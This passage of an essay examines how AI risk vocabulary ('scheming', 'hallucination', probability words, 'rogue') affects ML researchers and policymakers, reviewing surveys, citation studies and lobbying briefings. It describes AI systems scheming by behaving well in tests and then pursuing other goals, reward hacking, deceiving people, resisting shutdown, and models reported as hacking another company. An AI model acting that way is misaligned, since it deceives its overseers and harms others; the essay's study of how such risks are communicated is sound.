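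Describing an AI product in mental terms can also make its problems seem more excusable. Hao dislikes "hallucination" because it makes a false statement sound like a strange lapse that engineers will eventually fix, when the technology works by producing plausible text whether or not it is true. Hao also thinks that saying AI systems "read" books or are "inspired" by them helps companies avoid legal liability for using copyrighted work.

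The main argument for mental words is that they help people predict what a system will do. "It wants to protect its queen" is a good guide to a chess program's next move, whether or not the program wants anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. From the word "scheming", readers can similarly predict that a system will behave well during testing and differently when it has a chance to pursue its real goal, which they could not predict from "goal-conditioned text". Researchers can look for that pattern of behaviour without deciding whether the system is conscious.

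LaCroix and colleagues agree that metaphors can be useful in science. Psychologists' work on reward and learning influenced AI algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists explain how dopamine neurons work. They object to using such language where non-specialists will predictably take it literally, and they don't think a footnote disclaiming the everyday meaning is enough.

This objection is stronger for some implications of a word than for others. In everyday use, "scheming" suggests concealment, a change of behaviour when nobody is watching, malice and an inner life. The AI risk argument depends only on the first two. A writer could state them directly: "The system might behave well in tests so that its developers release it, and then pursue a different goal." This still implies that the system has a purpose, but not that it hates anyone. Bostrom and Hubinger's group rejected "drive"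 and "daemon" partly to avoid that sort of impression, so it is odd that "scheming" has become a standard term.

Experiments on what to call AI systems partly support the critics. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) reports two studies, with 397 and 622 people, on whether the name of an automated decision-making system changes people's opinions of it. People considered "artificial intelligence" more human-like and competent than systems with most of the other names, but they considered it less fair than an "algorithm" and trusted it less. Some comparisons showed no difference. A human-sounding name can therefore make a system seem more capable without making people trust it more. The studies compared names for systems, though, so they don't show how readers react when a writer says that an AI "deceived" somebody.

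### "Very likely" and the probability of doom

Words for probabilities are borrowed words too. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, "likely" for those above 66%, "unlikely" for those below 33% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers interpret the words this way. They showed 223 people 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind, and what the lowest and highest values they could have meant were.

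Among people who didn't see the IPCC's definitions, only two out of 65 gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%. Among those who could bring up the definitions by clicking a button, four out of 67 gave such a range. This is a strict test, since a range of 85% to 95% would fail it, but people's best estimates were also too close to 50%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), people's average estimate for "very unlikely" was 41%. Putting the numerical range next to the term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their estimates closer to the official meaning.

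The 41% figure probably exaggerates the problem. If the right answer is 5%, a confused person can guess up to 95 points too high but only 5 points too low, so careless answers raise the average. The sentences were also difficult. In the 2009 experiment, three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and anybody who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, British participants read simpler forecasts and took "unlikely" to mean about 19% in one experiment and 24% in another, well within the IPCC's range.

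If readers also pull verbal estimates about AI towards the middle, those estimates will make experts seem to agree more than they do. A researcher who calls catastrophe "very likely" and means 95% will sound less certain than intended, while one who calls it "very unlikely" and means 2% will sound more worried. Numbers largely avoid this problem. Readers may not know what Hubinger counts as extinction risk from AI or where the estimate comes from, but they can tell that "above 10%" is different from "above 90%".

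The choice of words for lower estimates also affects what readers think about. Juanchich and colleagues asked 481 people to choose a reason to complete a forecast. When the forecast called an event "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why it wouldn't happen, compared with only 20% when the forecast said there was "a small possibility" of it. People were also more likely to think that a scientist disagreed with other scientists if the scientist said "unlikely" (48%) rather than "a small possibility" (22%).

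Someone who puts the risk at 15% could say either "AI is unlikely to cause human extinction" or "there is a small probability that AI will cause human extinction". The first wording prompts readers to think of reasons for calm, and the second of ways extinction could happen. In another of the climate experiments, with 802 people, a range of 10–33% worked much like "a small probability", drawing attention to the possibility that the event would happen and suggesting more scientific agreement than "unlikely" did. But the wording didn't significantly change how concerned people felt.

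The choice of wording may still affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players who read that a landslide was "unlikely" were less likely to evacuate than those who read that it had "a small probability".

Juanchich and colleagues recommend the positive wording because it doesn't make climate science look more disputed than it is. That advice may not suit AI risk, where experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe and "a small probability" could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. *Verbal probabilities* notes that people interpret probability words differently depending on how severe the consequences are, so the severity of extinction could also affect how they interpret these words in arguments about AI risk.

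Exact figures can also mislead people by implying false precision, and Budescu observes that many people avoid them for this reason. A range such as "somewhere between 5% and 30%" would show readers more clearly how uncertain the writer is.

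## How do researchers from other fields respond?

Machine learning researchers already know how developers train AI systems and how a system can pass its tests and then fail in use, so they should find AI risk arguments easier to follow than most people do. They also have firm ideas about what counts as evidence, so when they reject an argument, it is hard to tell whether the wording put them off or they understood it and thought it was weak.

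### A pilot with eight introductions

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked 28 machine learning researchers who had published at leading conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI risk. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

The researchers' favourite was "More is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Their least favourites were an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and, in last place, a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Both are popular among effective altruists. In their comments, they repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and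 an emphasis on fear or existential risk.

Gates and Burns suggest that the texts the community likes best may not work for this audience, which seems to prefer technical writing by its own members. That may be right, but the introductions differed in content as well as style, and people can easily agree more with a text because it makes fewer or weaker claims. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, while one reader of the results noted that Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces were perhaps the most direct about that risk.

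The subject can't be the whole explanation, because second place went to a talk by Vael Gates that is entirely about alignment and existential risk. That talk describes what other machine learning researchers think of the arguments, which may have made it unusually interesting to the participants. They also knew that Gates was running the study.

The researchers could also see who had written the other pieces. A researcher might call an idea deep when it comes from a respected colleague but speculative when it comes from a stranger. Gates and Burns also gave everyone the introductions in the same order, with Carlsmith and Cotra straight after Steinhardt, and the comparison may have lowered those two's ratings. The top two, Steinhardt and Gates, averaged 5.7 and 5.4 for liking, and a commenter calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time.

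The pilot had no question about whether any of the introductions had changed people's minds. Someone who gave Steinhardt a 7 for agreement may have agreed just as much beforehand. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to present the same argument in two styles under the same author's name.

### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 recipients, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. The respondents rated their familiarity with four AI safety terms on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". One term was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people.

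| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, when 21% is the share who knew it well or a fair amount. More than 37% had heard of it, because 37% knew at least a little about it and the other 63% includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more.

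Field also asked about terms from machine learning itself, which helps put even the correct figures in context. Of the respondents, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the textbook principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. People can evidently work in a field for years without learning the names of some of its basic ideas.

Researchers can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Fewer than half as many knew the term "instrumental convergence" reasonably well. The survey used the word "drives", which Bostrom had rejected. Respondents seem to have had no trouble answering, though some may have been picturing a survival instinct.

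Field found that people less familiar with the safety terms tended to be less worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Among those who knew scalable oversight reasonably well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the research, rather than disagreeing with its premises.

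A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it and would learn the vocabulary as they read.

The sample also included some AI safety researchers, about 9% of the total, mostly from a fellowship that Field attended. They knew the terms and rejected the claim that people overstate the risks, giving it an average of 1.57 out of 5, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. A small group like this can produce a correlation in the whole sample even if the two things are unrelated among everyone else. Suppose the safety researchers scored two points higher on familiarity than the others, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3. Neither number is in the paper, but both are plausible. With the reported standard deviation of 1.19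 for the belief, the difference between the groups would by itself produce a correlation of about

−(0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × 1.73) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

That makes up most of the correlation Field found. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much of it remains among the people whose scepticism it is supposed to explain.

Field also ran a small experiment. Each participant rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four texts, chosen at random. The texts were an excerpt on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid near-future scenario, and a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants liked Russell's excerpt best. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no significant effect of any text.

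If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, we might expect a good introduction to do more than this. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading for less than five minutes also gives people little familiarity with a literature. And Field didn't compare a version with jargon to one without it, so the experiment can't show whether terminology matters.

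One participant complained that the texts offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others objected to extending a trend line into the future. Defining more terms would not answer either complaint. Another respondent, asked about misconceptions, wrote that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal" and that current language models have no motivations of their own. Bostrom used the same term to make a much more worrying claim, that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

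*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post by an insider, offers a different explanation for the field's inaction. It suggests that most machine learning researchers assume things will go well by default and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence to the contrary. Learning the vocabulary of AI risk would not necessarily change that assumption.

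Surveys leave it unclear how sceptical researchers are. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Unless different people skipped the two questions, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Field also cites the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed thousands of authors and found that roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. But Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggests they are not concerned about that threat. The results depend on who is asked as well as on the question. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging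 Face, objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

### Ninety-seven conversations

Talking to researchers seems to have had more effect than giving them something to read. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, though 76% had heard of AI safety. Gates put each argument to them in a sentence, so they didn't need to know the terms. One argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Another was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

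Opinion was split on both arguments. Those who disagreed often gave specific reasons: developers would catch problems in testing, people or other AI systems would supervise the machine, or nobody would design a training objective that gave it such incentives. These objections address the argument itself, and philosophers raise similar ones. People who had never heard of "alignment" could evidently still discuss the problem.

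Five or six months later, 51% said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. Those are large effects for one conversation, if the answers are accurate. But people who liked the interviewer may have exaggerated how much the interview mattered, and a lasting effect on beliefs doesn't necessarily mean more concern about AI. Gates also had no comparison group that read the same arguments, or that had no interview and kept working for six months while AI improved.

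In conversation, Gates could hear each person's objections and respond to those, whereas a writer has to guess which objections a reader will have or make the text longer by answering them all.

Gates asked some of the researchers whether they might work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of these said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive.

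### The arguments in machine learning terms

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, had already offered researchers some specific questions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, describe how it turned philosophical worries into five technical problems:

- **Negative side effects:** the system does damage while pursuing its task.
- **Reward hacking:** it finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.
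- **Scalable oversight:** people can't check everything it does.
- **Safe exploration:** it has to try new actions without causing harm.
- **Distributional shift:** it meets conditions that differ from its training.

Roytburg and Miller connect three AI safety problems to older ideas. They relate side effects to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking, and oversight to the challenge of supervising a superintelligence.

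The change in vocabulary also reflected a change in approach. In a passage that Field quotes, Steinhardt contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which allows thought experiments that would be implausible with today's technology. "Reward hacking" suits the engineering approach because researchers can produce it in a small experiment and try to stop it, which they can't do with a machine that turns the world into paperclips.

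The restatement also requires readers to accept less. Somebody can agree that a household robot shouldn't break plates, and spend a career on the problem, without believing that any machine will ever resist being switched off. Researchers who work on the technical problems therefore don't necessarily accept the argument that originally motivated that work.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most from peer-reviewed venues. The number published each year has grown since 2016, which fits the idea that "Concrete Problems" opened the subject to more people. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute the growth partly to the spread of deep learning, which would have created demand for more reliable systems anyway.

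They also sorted the papers by the kind of risk they address. The largest of the eight groups deals with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", includes the work on corrigibility. Their method probably exaggerates the contrast, since they searched for words beginning with "robust" and left out forum posts, where much of the discussion of corrigibility happens. Even so, a rise in the number of "AI safety" papers is poor evidence that more researchers accept the original argument.

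Richard Ngo's essay "The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective" is a better candidate for testing, because it presents the alignment problem itself to a machine learning audience. Gates was especially interested in testing it, but thought the revised version had come out a little too late for the pilot. Nobody seems to have compared it with a more philosophical version of the same argument.

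### Jargon and citations

Citation counts are a much larger but cruder record of how researchers respond to jargon. Alejandro Martínez (not the Martínez who studied legal language) and Stefano Mammola examined 21,486 papers on caves, which geologists, biologists and archaeologists all study. The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021) reports that papers with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract were cited less. None of the papers with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title.

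Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, ran a similar analysis of 64,813 philosophy papers, using rare words as a stand-in for jargon. After ten years, papers with simple titles had about 0.9 more citations than papers with complicated titles, and the average paper had 6.5. Noichl gives two possible reasons. Jargon may put off people who would otherwise have read the paper, or papers with more jargon may cover narrow topics that interest fewer people. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would give an author a reason to change the wording.

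*Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* compared common writing advice with citation counts and found that, for half of the suggestions, including those about brevity and clarity, papers that followed the advice had significantly fewer citations.

Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, provide the most useful evidence for AI risk, because they measured two kinds of jargon that roughly correspond to coined terms and borrowed words. They used 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. To find words that are distinctive of a subfield, they calculated

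association = log(P(word in subfield) ÷ P(word overall)) ÷ −log P(word and subfield together)

A score of 1 means the word and the subfield always go together, and 0 means they are unrelated. They then used a language model to generate substitutes for common words in each context, used those substitutes to separate the words' senses, and scored each sense separately. For "bias", the top substitute was "skew" in statistics, "charge" in optoelectronics and "preference" in cognitive psychology.

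In computer science, abstracts with more distinctive words tended to get fewer citations, but those that used more words in specialised senses tended to get more. Both kinds of jargon were associated with less interdisciplinary impact, a measure that combines how many subfields cite a paper, how evenly the citations are spread among them and how different the subfields are from one another. Distinctive words were associated with less interdisciplinary impact in all 19 fields, and specialised senses were in 13. In philosophy, specialised senses were associated with slightly more interdisciplinary impact.

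So a paper about "alignment" could do well among people who use the word in the same way and still do poorly in other fields. These findings are also correlations, and narrow topics could explain them as easily as they could explain Noichl's. Researchers also cite papers they disagree with, so citations show at most that someone noticed the work.

### The same words in neighbouring fields

The field closest to AI safety is AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination by automated systems. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. They could link 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors through five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if authors were labelled "safety" or "ethics" at random.

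Roytburg and Miller used vocabulary to define the two groups. They searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then labelled authors by the words in their papers. Co-authors share all the keywords in their joint papers, which pushes them towards the same label. Some of the 83.1% therefore comes from the method, and the rest doesn't show whether different vocabularies keep the groups apart or result from their separation.

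*Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified 4,317 of the papers and kept only 27% of those that Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety in that category. Another 31% were about reliability, and 32% were general machine learning papers that used safety words in another sense. The two classifications agreed much better on ethics. Part of the disagreement comes from the new scheme's deliberately narrower definition of safety, but it also shows that readers can learn little about a paper's subject from the word "safety" alone.

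The groups also disagree about substance. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes a paper from the ethics side that calls worries about losing control of AI "an extremely premature set of concerns". The quoted paper objects to the idea rather than its wording, arguing that AI would have to work at all before it could be dangerous by working too well. Roytburg and Miller describe two further disputes. Critics of AI safety argue that it diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, while critics of AI ethics argue that engineers can't easily build a demand for justice into a system.

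Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are more concerned with framing. They argue that presenting AI safety as a project to prevent extinction may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, and may lead people who don't expect a catastrophe to resist safety measures. This is plausible, but they reviewed published research, which can't show how many people the framing has put off.

Safety engineers used the word "safety" before AI researchers did, and some object to how AI researchers use it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI researchers confuse a safe system with one that does what its designers intended. A car that accelerates whenever the driver presses the pedal is working as intended, but it is unsafe if there is a wall in front of it. The paper therefore rejects the common view that alignment is part of safety.

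Translation can hide such distinctions altogether. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) points out that Chinese computer scientists have long used one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a greater focus on national security and crime. With *anquan* in both names, a Chinese reader might not notice the change.

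Agreeing on definitions might help, and some specialists want to try. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects for making AI more secure. A standard taxonomy of terms ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, which suggests that the experts saw it as a fairly cheap improvement rather than a solution to one of the field's main problems.

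Gekker and colleagues recommend compiling a glossary of rival definitions and testing whether new definitions improve people's understanding. They also warn against standardising definitions too early, because some arguments about words are really arguments about ideas. For example, a glossary that recorded the different meanings of "alignment" could not settle whose wishes or values an AI system should serve.

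## How do policymakers respond?

Politicians are non-specialists on most subjects they vote on, and few have staff who can spend much time on AI. Leticia García Martínez briefs British politicians for ControlAI, an advocacy organisation that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

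Politicians also need to be able to repeat an argument. If they back a campaign, constituents and colleagues will ask why, and they can't answer that it was "a compelling pitch from nice people". An argument full of technical detail might convince them in the meeting, but they may be unable to explain it a week later.

### Briefings in the British Parliament

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians and estimated, without testing their knowledge, that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Most of the parliamentarians had used a chatbot occasionally, for example to help with a speech.

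García Martínez warns that "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" are likely to confuse policymakers. Frontier systems are the most advanced AI models, and jailbreaking means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Apart from "AGI", these are everyday terms in the AI industry and have little to do with AI risk specifically. A briefing that avoids risk jargon such as "mesa-optimizer" may therefore still confuse readers if it uses "machine learning".

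Policymakers' gaps in knowledge can be very basic. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's follow-up on meetings up to February 2026, quotes an American campaigner who met a member of Congress unaware that people can't simply read how a language model works. The same campaigner met an office director who wanted help explaining what a data center is.

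Some people also assume that an AI system has to be conscious or evil to scheme. This assumption came up in actual conversations, so it is some evidence that outsiders give "scheming" its everyday meaning. Other obstacles had nothing to do with vocabulary. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to do it. One was confident that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it.

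ControlAI responds to the first of these with the slogan "AI is grown, not built", from the 2024 text *The Compendium*. Its five words are easy to repeat and cover one step of the inferential distance, which is that developers train AI systems rather than write their behaviour line by line. But "grown" doesn't by itself suggest danger, since farmers grow wheat quite predictably, and a politician who remembers only the slogan can't explain why a system would resist being switched off. García Martínez calls the slogan memorable but doesn't say how many politicians went on to use it.

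### What a signature measures

ControlAI asks each politician to sign a campaign statement. Staffers and MPs who saw it early on warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the politicians García Martínez had met had done so, and by February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

The warning was wrong, but signing commits a politician to less than it seems. The statement uses the word "extinction" only in its first sentence, which reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for action on "the risk of extinction from AI". A politician can accept this fact without holding any opinion on extinction. In the rest, signatories themselves declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce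 binding regulation. García Martínez treats a signature as a sign that a lawmaker understands the issue, but it is better evidence of a willingness to act, which is a different part of uptake.

The briefings also can't show that plain language persuaded anybody. García Martínez is an advocate describing her employer's campaign, and ControlAI had no comparison group that heard the same argument in jargon. Politicians who accept a 45-minute meeting with a stranger are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. The briefers also brought newspaper articles and a list of famous people who had signed an earlier statement about extinction, so plain language wasn't the only possible influence.

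García Martínez gives much of the credit to that list of names. A politician who is first told that "AI poses an extinction risk" is likely to ask "How so?" Politicians who see the names first take the claim more seriously before hearing any explanation, and sometimes remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Both openings are in plain English, but in García Martínez's account the second works better because of who is making the claim.

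A 2026 evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, by lgonza and a co-author, compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain. The evaluation isn't independent, as its authors acknowledge, because they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, much of their data came from ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on the draft. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who didn't support the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% signed.

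The rate therefore seems to have risen from a third to almost half, although the two figures may not have the same basis. ControlAI kept refining its explanation, but García Martínez says recruitment became easier once 40 to 50 politicians had signed, because they introduced colleagues and made signing look less risky. That could have raised the rate even if the explanation had stayed the same.

Some politicians signed without hearing the explanation at all. The 48.5% leaves out people who signed by email or before their meeting had started. If each of 160 meetings was with one politician who hadn't yet signed, the meetings produced

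0.485 × 160 ≈ 78 signatures,

which leaves 47 of the 125. The true number depends on how many politicians came to each meeting and how many meetings were follow-ups, but it could easily be a substantial share.

The evaluation places ControlAI at or near the top of its group for speed of recruitment, though the ranking depends on what is counted. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI signed up 93 parliamentarians in 16 months, about 47 of them MPs and the rest peers. That may still be the greater achievement, because the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and an issue voters already knew, and ControlAI had neither. But the evaluation compares campaigns on different subjects, not different wordings of the same argument.

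*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a late 2021 experiment in which the researchers worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as police arresting the wrong man because of facial recognition software. Others gave expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control emails, and expert information did about equally well.

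The experiment counted clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, as engagement, so it shows what attracts attention, not what people understood or believed. The journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, describes the recipients as legislative offices, so some of the clicks may have come from staff.

In-person briefings can also be tested with a comparison group. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending bills. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he met about 75 legislators, with briefings prepared on 16 bills. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI risk. A campaign could brief half of the politicians it meets in plain words and half in the field's usual terms, then ask all of them a month later to explain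 the argument.

### Congressional staff in 2023

Earlier, in May and June 2023, a researcher called Akash, who was working with the Center for AI Safety, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in Washington. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue between Akash and hath, describes the staffers as curious and extremely busy, with about "100 priorities" each. Akash had half expected them to dismiss the risk of extinction as science fiction, but few did. Staffers were grateful for the chance to ask what a large language model is, or how many companies build the most advanced ones.

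Akash had written a paper of more than 20 pages, but halfway through the trip started to bring a one-page summary instead. Staffers often asked whether Akash had draft legislation. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* reports that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Akash later helped, had met more than 50 staffers and was drafting a model bill. Staffers may find an AI risk argument most useful as a short text that they can amend.

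Akash rarely made superintelligence or loss of control the main point, instead including them in a longer list of dangers. Akash later wished they had been more prominent. ControlAI put extinction first. The signatures it collected don't establish that directness works better, because Akash wasn't collecting signatures, mostly met fairly junior staff, and went to Washington more than a year before ControlAI's campaign began.

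The American meetings reveal more about the gap between belief and action. Some staffers already worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", after the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Many seemed concerned about extinction and glad somebody else was thinking about it, but did not plan to work on it themselves. Only about 10% of offices were considering a leading role in legislation. Replacing jargon would not have answered the parliamentarian in Britain who stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

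Both authors warn that politicians and staffers are polite, so praise after a meeting means little. They looked for practical signs of interest, such as introductions to colleagues. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately, because García Martínez recommends Akash's account to readers.

### One sentence about extinction

Akash also helped draft the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which may be the most widely quoted sentence about AI risk. Published on 30 May 2023, it says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples of other "societal-scale risks" that deserve the same priority. ControlAI shows politicians the list of signatories, which includes the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

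The sentence contains no coined terms. It has "extinction" where an insider might have written "existential risk", and the closest thing to jargon is "societal-scale". Its 22 words have 43 syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of

0.39 × 22 + 11.8 × (43 ÷ 22) − 15.59 ≈ 16.1

By that formula, readers would need a college degree to follow it, though most adults would have little trouble.

The statement also gives no mechanism, date, probability or policy. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times the brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. Fewer people would probably have signed if it had explained how AI might cause extinction.

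The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk left no room for explanations, so they had to appear elsewhere. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) notes that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement, but the preamble is mostly about how hard people find it to voice such fears. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) compares AI with atomic energy and with pandemics before COVID-19. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (2023) reports that Hendrycks emailed CBS MoneyWatch a list of possible routes to disaster, including people using AI to create bioweapons. The statement covers both that danger and the very different one of a machine that resists correction.

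On the same day, *Statement on AI Extinction* announced the news on LessWrong in the hope that it would "bring AI x-risk further into the overton window". X-risk is short for existential risk, and the Overton window is the range of ideas people consider respectable. Insiders could evidently avoid jargon when writing for outsiders, but they still used it among themselves.

The plain sentence was easy to reuse. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in full in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, and ControlAI built its campaign statement around it. Akash thought contributing to it had more than a hundred times the impact of many other projects.

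Leaving out the mechanism also had a drawback. Politicians who repeat the sentence can answer "How so?" only by pointing to its signatories, whom some listeners distrust. Parliamentarians sometimes objected to García Martínez that the heads of AI companies were exaggerating to attract investment. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do so. This may well show that the signatories are sincere, but they could still be mistaken. The statement contains no premise for a sceptic to examine, so the argument easily turns into one about motives.

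### "Going rogue"

By 2026, American lawmakers were describing catastrophe in their own words. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reproduces a news report on a House roundtable that April. Representative Eli Crane, a former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". A colleague compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*, and others asked about pornographic fakes and chatbots that handle government data. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and then called for serious funding for AI safety research. In the report, neither Crane nor Atkinson gives a reason for expecting destruction or survival.

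Policymakers' preferred word in the autumn was "rogue". In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI models were responsible for hacking Hugging Face, another AI company. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, quotes Senator Josh Hawley's letter to OpenAI about "incidents of AI models going rogue" and "the existential risk of new AI products". Hawley also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" In another letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal complains of "rogue operations" and of a new model that is "more prone to deception" (Blumenthal, 2026).

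Lawmakers may have picked up "rogue" from the news. A letter from Rep. Casar's office uses the milder phrase "unsanctioned actions" for a related incident, but a footnote cites a Politico story about OpenAI's "rogue models". House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cite a Wired story about a "rogue AI agent" in their own letter.

"Rogue" is easy to understand and repeat, and it fits models that acted without permission. But it also suggests that something obedient has turned disobedient, like a rogue police officer. In the AI risk argument, a system may never have had the goal its makers intended, and may only have looked obedient in training. This difference may not matter much to Hawley, who wants to know who should pay for the damage, but it matters a great deal for preventing the next incident, because a system that was never aligned won't necessarily show any change before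 it causes harm.

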